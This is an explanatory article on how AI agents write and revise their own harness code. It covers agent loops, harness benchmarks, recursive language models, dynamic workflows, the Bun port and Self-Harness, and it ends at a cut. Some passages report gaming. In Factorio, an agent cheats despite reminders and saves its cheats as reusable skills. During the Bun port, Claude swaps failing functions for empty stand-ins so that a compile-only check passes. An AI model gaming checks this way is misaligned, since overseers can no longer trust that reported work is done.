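# AI Systems That Write Their Own Orchestration Code

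## What a harness is and what it means for a model to write one

An AI agent is a large language model together with a program that lets the model act. The program feeds the model text, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps a record of what happened and ends the run. Engineers call this program a harness, or a scaffold. In the early years of agents, people wrote the harness. Models can now write and revise harness code themselves during a task, between tasks and in training. Much of the code they write makes up for their own weaknesses.

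### The agent loop

Without a harness, a language model turns one piece of text into another. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A model that has just written "now I will run the tests" has not run anything. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Code as Agent Harness*, accordingly define the harness as the software layer that turns a stateless model into an agent capable of long tasks. The smallest working version takes about ten lines:

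```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    prompt = join(tool_descriptions, history)   # assemble the input
    reply  = model(prompt)                      # call the model
    history.append(reply)
    action = parse(reply)                       # look for a tool call
    if action is None:                          # none found: stop
        return reply
    result = run(action)                        # e.g. a shell command
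    history.append(result)                      # add the output to the record
```

Suppose the task is to repair a program that misreads dates. On the first pass, the model replies with a request to list the files in the folder. The harness finds that request in the reply, carries it out and adds the listing to the history. On the second pass, the model receives the task, its own first reply and the listing, and replies with a request to open one of the files. The loop ends when the model sends a reply that contains no request. The model appears to remember earlier steps because the harness sends it the text of those steps again.

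A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it. Li (2026), in *From Prompt to Harness*, built a compact coding agent named Coderlet around this distinction. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, Coderlet is designed to reject the call before it affects the computer and to include the rejection in the model's next input. If the same reply also contains a valid call, the harness runs that one and returns both results in the order of the calls. If a command changes a file, the change remains even if the harness then fails to save its log.

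### Four parts and the weaknesses they cover

The ten-line loop works for short tasks but breaks in a few predictable places on long ones. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide the code in fuller harnesses into four parts, each of which compensates for a particular weakness of the model.

*Context and state* code handles the conversation history, which grows on every pass and can exceed the amount of text a model accepts at once. It selects what to send and shortens or summarises older steps, a practice known as context compaction. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness with a single tool, has no such code. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent on 45 hard programming tasks, and 11 attempts ended because the conversation no longer fitted. Claude Code and OpenCode, two harnesses with compaction,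 each lost at most one attempt this way. However, compaction led to fewer additional solutions than these counts suggest, because Claude Code and OpenCode also failed most of the tasks on which mini-SWE-agent ran out of space.

*Control of the loop* deals with a model that repeats a failing command or keeps rereading the same file. The "repeat" in the pseudocode has no limit, so control code caps the number of steps, counts repeated errors and, past some threshold, inserts an instruction to try another approach. It may also hand a subtask to a second copy of the model. Control code also distinguishes a finished task from an unfinished reply. Providers and harnesses limit the length of a single reply, and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when Qwen3.8-27B reached that limit. Liu and Han counted 34 attempts that ended this way across 445 tasks, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code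 reached its own limit in 52 attempts, prompted the model to continue, and lost one.

The *action interface* covers everything between the model's text and the machine: the tool descriptions, the parser, the isolated environment where commands run, and the code that trims their output. Its typical problem is a malformed call, such as one with a wrong argument name or a file edit in a format the editing tool cannot apply. A model may fail here even after identifying the right fix.

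*Verification and recovery* deals with models that stop too early. The minimal loop ends at the first reply without a tool call, whether or not the model has checked its work, and Shah and Kathrotia count premature stopping among the most common failures in coding and terminal tasks. Verification code intercepts the stop, runs a test suite or another check, and returns any errors to the model as new input. Designers often attach this code at a hook, a fixed point in the loop, such as "before stopping", where an extra function can run without changing the loop.

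These parts depend on one another. A filter that shortens command output to save space can cut the error message that a later check needs. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, also treats their design choices as interdependent and warns against evaluating them in isolation. These dependencies matter a good deal once a program starts editing the parts automatically.

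### How much the choice of harness matters

Researchers measure what a harness contributes by using a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, and changing only the code around the model. A verifier, usually a test suite, checks whether each attempt solved its task.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, a gap at the edge of statistical significance. Token use differed far more. Per solved task, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) in Goose, 841,000 in OpenHands-SDK and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly forty times the Goose figure. The average number of turns was similar, 18 in Goose and 22 in OpenCode,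 so most of the gap probably comes from the amount of text per turn. Part of it may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens.

The agents also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK submitted wrong solutions as finished work on six tasks with one model and eight with the other, while Goose and OpenCode never did. A user who sees only the pass rate would not know that OpenHands-SDK needs more checking than the other two.

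Small differences in pass rate between harnesses may be due to chance, because a model does not solve the same tasks every time even in an unchanged harness. To control for this, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning with nothing changed also altered 13%. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness scored highest with all seven models, but some pairings of model and harness did show effects. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger task set, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models,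 and three to four times as much with another.

Vendors' own harnesses show no clear advantage either. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested one Claude Opus model and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, comparing each vendor's own harness with a neutral one. The differences were −1.25 points for the Claude model and +0.6 points for GPT-5.5.

Results outside programming are similar. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Among the eleven models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the choice of harness for 0.36%. Some very weak models inflate the first number; among the five strongest models, the shares were 65.6% and 16.5%. A single model's pass rate in one harness differed from its own average by as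 much as 9.2 points, and the mean cost of a run ranged from $0.29 in the cheapest harness to $0.53 in the most expensive. Koc belongs to the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and several co-authors maintain it, but OpenClaw led the runner-up by only 0.01 points.

Earlier comparisons found much wider spreads. Liu and Han cite one of 23.8 points across six harnesses and another of 27.4 points across five. In the second study, however, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A poor harness can evidently make a good model perform badly. Among competent harnesses, the choice of harness has a small average effect on success and often a large effect on cost, and both effects depend on the model. Rewriting something like the ten-line loop can therefore bring larger gains than rewriting a mature product, and a repair that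 helps one model may not help another.

### From hand-built to self-written harnesses

People built the first harnesses by hand. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues presented in 2023, alternated written reasoning with actions and their results. *Agent Harness Engineering*, an essay on Addy Osmani's website, still describes a ReAct loop as the main agent loop. SWE-agent followed in 2024 with a coding interface designed for models rather than human programmers. Engineers improved these harnesses by reading failed runs and fixing what had gone wrong. Later tools automated part of this work by searching for better prompts or better ways to divide a job among several model calls. The newest systems also edit the harness's runtime code, which those tools left unchanged.

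One motive for having models write harnesses is that people have made slow progress writing them by hand. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model constant across successive releases of agent harness software and found that quality rose and fell with particular design changes. According to Liu and Han's account of the study, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled token use.

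Self-scaffolding means that a model writes or revises the harness code through which it, or another copy of it, operates. Research on the subject also covers related cases in which a different, often stronger, model writes the code. These forms differ in which model writes the code, when it does so, what it may edit, and who decides whether to keep a change.

An agent in the middle of a task may write a test, a temporary tool or a short workflow script and use it at once. Fu and colleagues call these "agent-initiated code artifacts" and separate them from the infrastructure that the system's builders supply. Between tasks, a model can revise that supplied infrastructure, which affects every later run. A model can also be trained to write orchestration code, so that the ability is encoded in its weights. *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) reported an example in June, a family of open-weight models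 from DeepReinforce that were built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and advertised as "Self-Scaffolding LLMs for Agentic Coding".

In Self-Harness, the model that does the tasks also patches the harness, whereas Meta-Harness gives that job to a separate coding agent. Shah and Kathrotia consider a separate writer necessary when the model that does the tasks is small or specialises in something other than code. The writer may be allowed to edit a few functions at hooks, the whole harness program, or the improving program itself, as in STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. A model can also start with only a description. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus had a language model write a specification for a coding agent and reports that a coding agent can implement itself from such a document alone.

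The decision to keep a change is informal during a task, where the agent simply goes on using a script or drops it. Between tasks, experimenters usually set up an acceptance gate, a rule that compares the revised harness with the old one and admits or rejects it. The other roles in such an experiment have names too. The task agent is the model and harness that do the tasks, and the proposer is the model or coding agent that writes changes, starting from a simple seed harness. The proposer works from traces. A trace is the full record of one run: messages, tool calls, outputs and the verifier's verdict. Shah and Kathrotia write the whole problem as a constrained optimisation:

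```
choose h to maximise   E[ R(τ) ]
subject to             E[ C(τ) ] ≤ B   and   G(h, h0) = 1
```

Here *h* is the harness, and τ is the trace the frozen model produces inside it. *R* is the verdict, 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. *C* is the number of tokens used, and *B* is the token budget. *G* is the acceptance gate, which is 1 when the candidate passes its comparison with the starting harness *h0*. The averages *E* are over all the tasks the agent might meet, but a search can try only a small sample of them.

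Chance affects results even within the sample, so researchers distinguish pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, from pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.5% on pass@1 and 75.1% on pass@3 but solved only 48.8% of tasks in all three attempts. A gate that relies on one attempt per task can easily accept a change that scored well by luck.

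Experimenters also split the tasks into held-in tasks, whose traces the proposer receives, and held-out tasks, whose traces it does not. A change that merely encodes the answers to the held-in tasks should therefore not improve scores on the held-out tasks. A blog review of Self-Harness, *self harness harnesses that improve themselves*, objects that Self-Harness's acceptance gate uses the held-out scores even though the proposer never receives the held-out traces. Repeated selection on those scores can still fit the harness to the held-out tasks, so an independent test requires tasks that neither the proposer nor the gate has used.

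## Code a model writes while it works on a task

When an agent writes a program in the middle of a task, the program does part of the work of the ten-line loop. It makes many calls in an order the model chose beforehand and keeps the results in variables instead of in the conversation.

### From single calls to programs

Suppose the agent that repairs date handling has to find out which of 60 source files use the faulty function and whether the tests for those files pass. If the model requests one file per pass, the job takes at least 60 passes, each with a longer history than the last. A short program needs one pass:

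```
failing = []
for path in list_files("src"):
    if "parse_date(" in read_file(path):
        result = run_tests(path)
        if not result.passed:
            failing.append((path, result.first_error))
print(failing)
```

The loop replaces 60 separate requests, and the first condition replaces a decision the model would otherwise make after reading each file. Only the printed list enters the conversation. But the model has to decide everything before the program runs. If it had read the files one at a time, it might have found in the third that the fault was elsewhere and stopped, whereas the program goes through all 60.

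In 2024, Xingyao Wang and colleagues introduced CodeAct, a method that uses code as the general format for an agent's actions. Many agents at the time produced a structured request that named one tool and its arguments. A CodeAct agent writes Python instead, in the same loop as ReAct.

Current products offer the same technique under the name programmatic tool calling. DeepSeek's harness includes a Code mode, in which model-written code directs several rounds of tool calls. Cloudflare has a similar feature, also called Code Mode. According to laiso's *ultracode and Dynamic Workflows*, the model writes the steps as one TypeScript program, which then runs without further calls to the model.

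### Recursive language models

A CodeAct agent still receives the user's whole input in the conversation, so a very long document overflows the model's input limit, or context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) moved the input out of the conversation as well. For example, the procedure below counts how many of the several thousand user questions in a file ask about a place.

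1. The harness opens a Python session that keeps its variables between passes. It stores the whole file there as one string and adds a function that calls a fresh copy of the model.
2. The model receives only the length of the string, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The model writes code that prints a few lines, to learn the format.
4. It then writes a loop that cuts the string into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy and stores the answers.
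5. Ordinary code combines the answers and puts the result into a variable called `Final`. The harness returns the contents of that variable and stops.

For the counting task, steps 4 and 5 might look like this:

```
lines  = prompt.split("\n")
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    piece   = "\n".join(lines[i:i+100])
    labels += ask_copy("Label each question by topic:\n" + piece).split("\n")
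Final = labels.count("place")
```

After each pass, the harness adds only the code and a shortened version of its output to the history. If the window holds *K* tokens and each pass adds *c*, the model has at most *K/c* passes. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for at most 136 passes of 2,000 tokens each, and each pass can launch any number of calls. The answer can also be longer than the window, because the program assembles it in a variable and the model never has to write it out in one reply.

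Other harnesses let a model delegate work to copies of itself, usually through a separate tool. With such a tool, the model has to write out every assignment, which in practice limits it to a few. A loop in the model's code can instead make one call for each line of the input, or for each pair of lines.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of long input. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a body of source code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model gets 1,000 documents and has to combine facts from several of them to answer each question. In OOLONG, it has to classify nearly every line of the input and count the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider nearly every pair of lines. The table gives GPT-5's scores in per cent, with the mean cost per task where the paper reports one. The model's code cannot call copies of the model at depth 0 but can at depth 1.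 At depth 3, the copies have their own sessions and can call further copies.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Input length (tokens) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with calls to copies | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
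| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Moving the input out of the conversation accounts for most of the gain on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few passages. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model scores 88.0 at depth 0, where it can't call copies of itself, and OpenCode with the input in a file beats every recursive setting. Calls to copies help when the answer depends on nearly every line. Without them, the program can only match keywords, and GPT-5 scores lower on OOLONG than it does unaided.

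The OOLONG set has 50 tasks, so the lead of depth 1 over OpenCode on it amounts to two tasks. The Pairs set has 20. The comparison with compaction somewhat favours the recursive method, because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries to keep costs down.

Costs are moderate on average but hard to predict for a single run. GPT-5 wrote the code, and GPT-5-mini answered the calls to copies. A run at depth 1 on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99, while reading the documents with GPT-5-mini would alone have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The median recursive run was cheaper than the median direct call to GPT-5, but the mean was higher because some runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. On OOLONG at depth 2, the mean cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

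Greater depth can also lower a model's score. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and at greater depth its copies made them too. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, although its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.0.

The model also has to find a sensible way to split the task. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the model scored higher than it had unaided in both mathematics (32.0%) and computer science (46.0%).

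### Tools and workflows written for one task

Some agents write their own tools while they work. Live-SWE-agent, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues presented in November 2025, starts from mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. It prompts the model to consider, while working on a bug, whether writing a tool would help. The model might write a small editing script that replaces one passage in a file and reports whether the replacement succeeded, then call that script from the shell for the rest of the task. Such a script adds to the model's action interface for that task and leaves the loop around the model unchanged.

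A model can also write the program that directs other agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes how Claude Code does this. Claude writes a JavaScript program, called a dynamic workflow, for a particular task, and a separate runtime executes it in the background. Each call to `agent()` starts a subagent, a fresh copy of the model with its own conversation. Without a workflow, Claude decides after every result which subagent to start next, and the results fill up its context. In a workflow, the script contains the loop and the conditions and stores the results, and Claude receives only the final answer.

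In Anthropic's sample script, one subagent lists the source files in a folder, the script starts another subagent for each file to look for missing login checks, and the last line returns the findings. To make an interrupted run repeatable, the runtime blocks the script from reading the clock or drawing random numbers. A relaunched script therefore issues the same calls in the same order and can reuse saved results up to the first failure. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D and B fails, the runtime reuses only A's result on relaunch and reruns B, C and D, even if C or D had finished.

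*Ingest*, a third-party summary of an earlier version of this documentation, gives limits of 16 subagents at once and 1,000 per run. It also notes that no independent evaluation has compared the design with alternatives. Most of the public evidence comes from people who have used workflows on real projects.

### Who wrote the workflows in the Bun port

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 dynamic workflows that ran 64 copies of Claude at their peak. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

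Sumner designed the process, and Claude wrote the workflow code that carried it out. The post does not print the scripts, and Sumner labels the one loop he shows as pseudocode. But he approximately quotes a prompt telling Claude to "kick off a dynamic workflow", and he describes "prompting Claude to edit the loop" when something went wrong. This fits Anthropic's description of the feature, in which Claude writes the script. Sumner adds that without the feature he would have had to write his own harness.

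Sumner set much of the structure in his prompts. For each piece of work, one Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and none of the first Claude's reasoning. Sumner also chose the order of the phases: a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, a trial on three files, the translation of all 1,448 files, fixes for about 16,000 compiler errors, and finally the tests.

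Sumner also found the faults in the workflows. About two minutes into the full translation, several Claudes sharing one copy of the project began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid those commands. In the test phase, some tests opened every available network connection or started about 10,000 processes. An instruction was not enough to prevent this, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processor time, but the machine still crashed several times.

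The work before the merge cost around $165,000 at API prices, or about $114 per translated file. About 92% of the input tokens were cached text, which the system had already processed and could reread at a discount. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, though he says the realistic alternative was not to do it at all.

The final version passed Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million individual checks on each of three platforms and no test skipped or deleted. The suite was an unusually good verifier because its tests were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Even so, 19 known regressions got through. In one, a step inside a debugging check ran in Zig's release builds but was left out of Rust's. Nobody repeated the port without the reviewing agents, so it is unclear how much of the result came from them and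 how much from the tests.

### Harnesses that load their agent's code

Scripts and workflows run inside a harness that someone else built. A few harnesses also let the agent extend the harness while it is running.

Pi is a coding agent created by Mario Zechner. It has a small core, and users can ask it to write its own extensions. Pi's *Extensions* describes these as TypeScript modules that can add tools and commands or run at hooks in the agent's loop. Pi can load a changed extension without restarting. Ronacher describes the agent writing the code, reloading it, testing it and repeating until the extension works. An extension can also save data in the session file, so its state survives a reload. Pi loads extensions from a project folder or the user's home directory, so code written for one task can affect later ones.

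The company Prime Intellect released Prime Agent in August 2026. It builds on Pi and on recursive language models. The model has a single tool, a Python session that persists from pass to pass. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* describes files, tools and subagents as things the model reaches from code in that session. A call to a subagent immediately returns a handle, and the subagent's answer arrives later as a message. In the meantime, the parent can do other work and send the subagent further instructions.

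The agent can also create, change and delete four kinds of stored material: notes added to its prompt, memories, subagent descriptions and skills, which may include Python code. The `/refine` command reads the record of the current run and makes the smallest edit that seems useful. The agent can run this command itself when it notices a repeated failure. The agent cannot change the base system prompt, and a user can undo an edit by giving its number.

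Prime Intellect compared Prime Agent with other harnesses on nine long tasks, using three models. Prime Agent scored higher in 20 of the 27 comparisons, often by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The large differences depended on the model. On a version of OOLONG, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.94 in Prime Agent and 0.50 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.90 in Prime Agent and 0.92 in Claude Code. Prime Intellect was evaluating its own product. The comparisons also covered whole harnesses, so they cannot isolate the effect of the code the agent wrote.

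In Factorio, a game about building automated factories, Prime Agent used `/refine` to save efficient machine layouts as skills, and its production score rose from run to run. It then found that it could use the game's remote-control commands to place finished resources directly into machines. Prime Intellect had set up a recurring reminder not to cheat, but the agent continued. The score did not distinguish building from cheating, so `/refine` began to save better ways of cheating as skills.

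In DeepSeek Harness, still a developer preview, every part of the harness is a replaceable plugin, including the agent loop, storage and the user interface. In its Creator mode, developers can inspect the running system, try out plugins in memory and combine them into new modes. When a plugin unloads, the framework also removes everything it registered, according to the architecture document quoted in noze's *DeepSeek Harness*. A failed experiment should therefore leave little behind in the harness. However, DeepSeek addresses its description of Creator mode to human developers and doesn't indicate how much plugin code the agent writes. There is better evidence that Pi and Prime Agent modify themselves.

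### An example with 400 log files

The following figures are illustrative. A company has 400 log files from failed overnight jobs and wants to know the cause of each failure. The files contain 800,000 tokens in total. Of these, 320 are short, with 1,500 tokens each and a single error line, and 80 are long, with 4,000 tokens each and several errors. The model writes this script:

```
results = load("partial.json")             # empty on the first run
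for f in files:
    if f.name in results: continue         # done before a restart
    model = CHEAP if f.text.count("ERROR") == 1 else STRONG
    for attempt in range(3):               # one try, two retries
        try:
            results[f.name] = ask(model, QUESTION, f.text)
            save("partial.json", results)
            break
        except CallFailed:                 # timeout or unusable reply
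            pass
missing = [f.name for f in files if f.name not in results]
print(tally(results), "unread:", missing)
```

Suppose 20 files fail on the first attempt, 16 short and 4 long. Five of them, 4 short and 1 long, fail again, and 2 fail a third time. The script then makes 400 + 20 + 5 = 425 calls. With 200 tokens of instructions per call, the cheap model reads 340 × 1,700 = 578,000 tokens and the strong model reads 85 × 4,200 = 357,000. The strong model uses another three calls and 15,000 tokens to write the script and read its output.

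| | One prompt | Generated script |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model calls | 1 | 428 |
| Tokens read by the strong model | 800,000 | 372,000 |
| Tokens read by the cheap model | 0 | 578,000 |
| Total tokens read | 800,000 | 950,000 |

The script uses 19% more input than a single prompt. If the cheap model's price is a tenth of the strong model's, the input costs 46% less. If the prices were the same, the input would cost 19% more, but the script would still work with a context window far smaller than 800,000 tokens and resume where it stopped after a crash.

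The ordinary agent loop would do much worse than either. If the model opened one file per pass and the harness resent all the earlier files each time, the model would read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) tokens, or about 160 million. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text, but the history would still outgrow most context windows long before the last file.

### How generated scripts fail

This script retries only when its code can detect an error. If the cheap model returns a plausible but wrong cause, the script stores the answer as a success. The routing rule makes this more likely for some files, since a log with one error line can still be difficult to diagnose.

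Code that catches too many errors does more damage. Suppose the script looked up a misspelt field in every reply and caught all exceptions instead of only `CallFailed`. Every call would succeed and cost money, but the lookup would fail, and the script would discard the error and try again. After 1,200 calls it would have no results. The list of unread files would expose the problem. Without that list, the model would receive an empty tally with no explanation. In a recursive language model, shortening the output to save tokens can also hide such an error, because the model never sees most of what its program produced.

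Loops can also produce far more calls than intended. To find logs with a common cause, a script might use a second loop inside the first to compare every file with every other, which turns 400 calls into 79,800. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of exploding costs from calls to copies to future work. Claude Code limits such a run by capping the number of agents. It also shows a warning once a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning does not stop the run. Prime Agent accepts limits on turns, tokens and time for unattended work.

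Partial results can look complete even when nothing has gone wrong in the code. In a Claude Code workflow, a subagent that stops responding gets up to five restarts. Each restart begins without the record of the earlier attempt, but any files that attempt changed stay changed. If the sixth attempt also stalls inside a parallel step, the run continues with an empty value in place of the answer. Anthropic's sample script removes empty values before it returns, so an audit of 50 files that lost three subagents would return 47 results with no mention of the other three. Anthropic's own research workflow handles missing answers more carefully, and its report lists claims as unverified if the checking agents could not finish.

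A check can also pass on unfinished work. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for code that compiled, and Claude replaced some functions that had compiler errors with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins compiled, so a workflow that checked only for compiler errors would have counted those functions as done. Claude had also begun to add long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

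## How a model turns its own failures into changes to its harness

During the Bun port, Sumner noticed what was going wrong and told Claude what to change. Self-Harness gives both jobs to the model that does the tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, run a frozen model on a set of tasks, sort its failures into patterns and ask the same model for small changes to its own harness. (This group is separate from the one behind recursive language models, whose first author is also called Zhang.) One round of the loop has five steps:

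1. The task agent attempts every held-in and held-out task with the current harness.
2. An evaluation program gives each failed held-in run a three-part signature and groups the runs whose signatures are identical.
3. The same model, now acting as proposer, receives a description of these groups and writes several small edits to the harness.
4. The task agent attempts all the tasks again with each edit in turn, and an acceptance gate compares the results with those of the current harness.
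5. The program merges the accepted edits into the harness for the next round. If no edit passes, the harness stays as it was.

### Failure signatures

A verifier's error message does not reliably show what needs fixing. Two runs may both end in a timeout, one because the model kept repeating a failing command and the other because it started a download that was too large. Code that interrupts repeated commands would help only the first run. The signature therefore records three things about each failed run: what the verifier finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to it, and the general mechanism behind that behaviour.

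In one failed run on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a script that extracts data from a program file. It wrote the script but ran into errors when it tried to overwrite and edit it. It kept trying to change the file, then deleted it and stopped, so the verifier found no script. The table compares this run with two invented ones, and its labels are illustrative.

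| Run | What the verifier rejected | Role of the agent's behaviour | Mechanism |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Extraction script | Required file missing | Direct cause | Deletes output after failed edits |
| Invented run 1 | Required file missing | Direct cause | Keeps exploring and never writes output |
| Invented run 2 | Required file missing | Direct cause | Deletes output after failed edits |

The extraction run and invented run 2 form a group. The verifier reported the same problem in invented run 1, but that run stays outside the group because the model never started writing, and that failure needs a different fix.

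The grouping is mechanical, but the last two labels depend on an interpretation of the trace. Because labels must match exactly, inconsistent ones can split one common fault into several that look rare. The evaluation program puts large groups first, along with those that seem easiest to act on. For each group it lists the number of runs, some example tasks, the shared symptoms and the verifier's evidence, but it does not suggest a remedy.

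Groups of failed runs are more reliable evidence of faults in the harness than single runs. A failed run may contain a mistyped search pattern or a one-off timeout as well as a real fault, and Shah and Kathrotia argue that nobody can tell such accidents from real faults using one trace. An optimiser that reacts to each failure separately adds rules against accidents that would not have recurred. Over many rounds, these rules fill the prompt and begin to contradict one another.

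### Harness fault or model limit

Some failures recur because the model lacks the knowledge to do the task, and changing the harness will not fix them. Self-Harness relies on the proposer to recognize these failures. The proposer should pick a failure pattern only if the evidence supports it and some editable part of the harness could plausibly address it. It should skip patterns that reflect an unusually hard task, an unstable result or a limit of the model, and propose nothing if no suitable pattern remains.

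Shah and Kathrotia describe a more specific test, which compares the model's reasoning with what happened in the run, over several attempts at the same task. They blame the harness if the model identified the right file or fix but something around the model failed. For instance, the editing tool may have rejected the change's format, the shell may have lost its working directory, compaction may have removed an earlier instruction, or the agent's loop may have ended before the tests ran. They also blame the harness if the model solves the task on at least one retry but such a fault stops it on others. They blame the model if every tool call worked, all the results stayed in its context and every attempt still got the substance wrong. In that case, the loop should not propose an edit to the harness.

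If an agent repairing date handling writes a correct fix but the editing tool rejects it because of a wrong argument name, a more tolerant tool would solve the problem. But the tool might instead accept a fix that treats 1900 as a leap year, and the agent might repeat that mistake in every attempt. A hook that runs the tests could then show the agent that its answer is wrong, but it would not teach the agent the rule for century years.

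Shah and Kathrotia also describe ways to locate a fault within a trace. An analyser can compare a passing and a failing run of the same task and look for where they diverge. It can also work back from the final error to the earliest step that wrote or misread the faulty value. The task agent can also report which tools or instructions hindered it, as long as the analyser keeps only the reports that the trace confirms.

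An analyser that attributes a failure to the harness whenever a retry succeeds will often be wrong, however, because results vary even when nothing changes. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three harnesses. On DABstep, a set of questions about financial data, between 14.0% and 17.3% of tasks had a different result the second time, depending on the harness. On SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of spreadsheet tasks, between 3.8% and 5.8% did.

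Removing a symptom may also leave the underlying problem in place. In one case from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was improving another model for terminal tasks and could change that model's training or its harness. After training on examples of how to recover from errors and complete tasks, the model solved 13 of 50 validation tasks. Astra then repaired the harness's parser and its handling of terminal output, without retraining the model. The number of turns with parser errors fell from 35 to 23, but the model solved only 9 tasks, and Astra went back to the earlier harness. The drop of four tasks could be chance, but the parser errors had looked like a clear harness fault, and fixing a third of them brought no visible benefit.

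In Self-Harness, the model also has to identify its own limits. A model that misunderstands a task may misread the trace of its failure for the same reason. The gate provides some protection because even a misguided edit has to pass the tests.

### Writing the edits

Besides the failure patterns, the proposer receives a list of the parts it may edit, records of successful behaviour to preserve, and summaries of edits it has already tried. It writes several proposals in parallel, which must differ in more than wording. Each proposal should change only what its target requires, and it includes a short record of the pattern it addresses, the part of the harness it changes, its intended effect and what it might break. If a later round goes wrong, an engineer can use these records to find out why an edit was made.

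The seed harness uses Deep Agents, a toolkit from LangChain. The proposer can change only the file that configures it and cannot replace the toolkit's agent loop. At the start, the agent has a short system prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The file also contains small functions that return settings such as the opening instruction, the advice on checking work, the list of subagents and a limit on tool calls, which is initially off. The proposer can rewrite these instructions, turn on the limit, define subagents or add code that runs around each call to the model. The edits that survived were small, such as telling MiniMax M2.5 to create the required output file early.

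In Self-Harness, the proposer also works differently from the task agent, although both use the same model. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, reports from the Self-Harness paper and public code that the proposer receives text and returns a structured plan, which a separate program applies. In Xu's own system, the proposer is a coding agent that runs inside the harness it is changing, reads the complete run records and edits the files directly. An improvement to that harness, such as a better tool for reading long files, would therefore also help the proposer make the next revision, whereas the Self-Harness proposer benefits less from its own changes.

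### The acceptance gate

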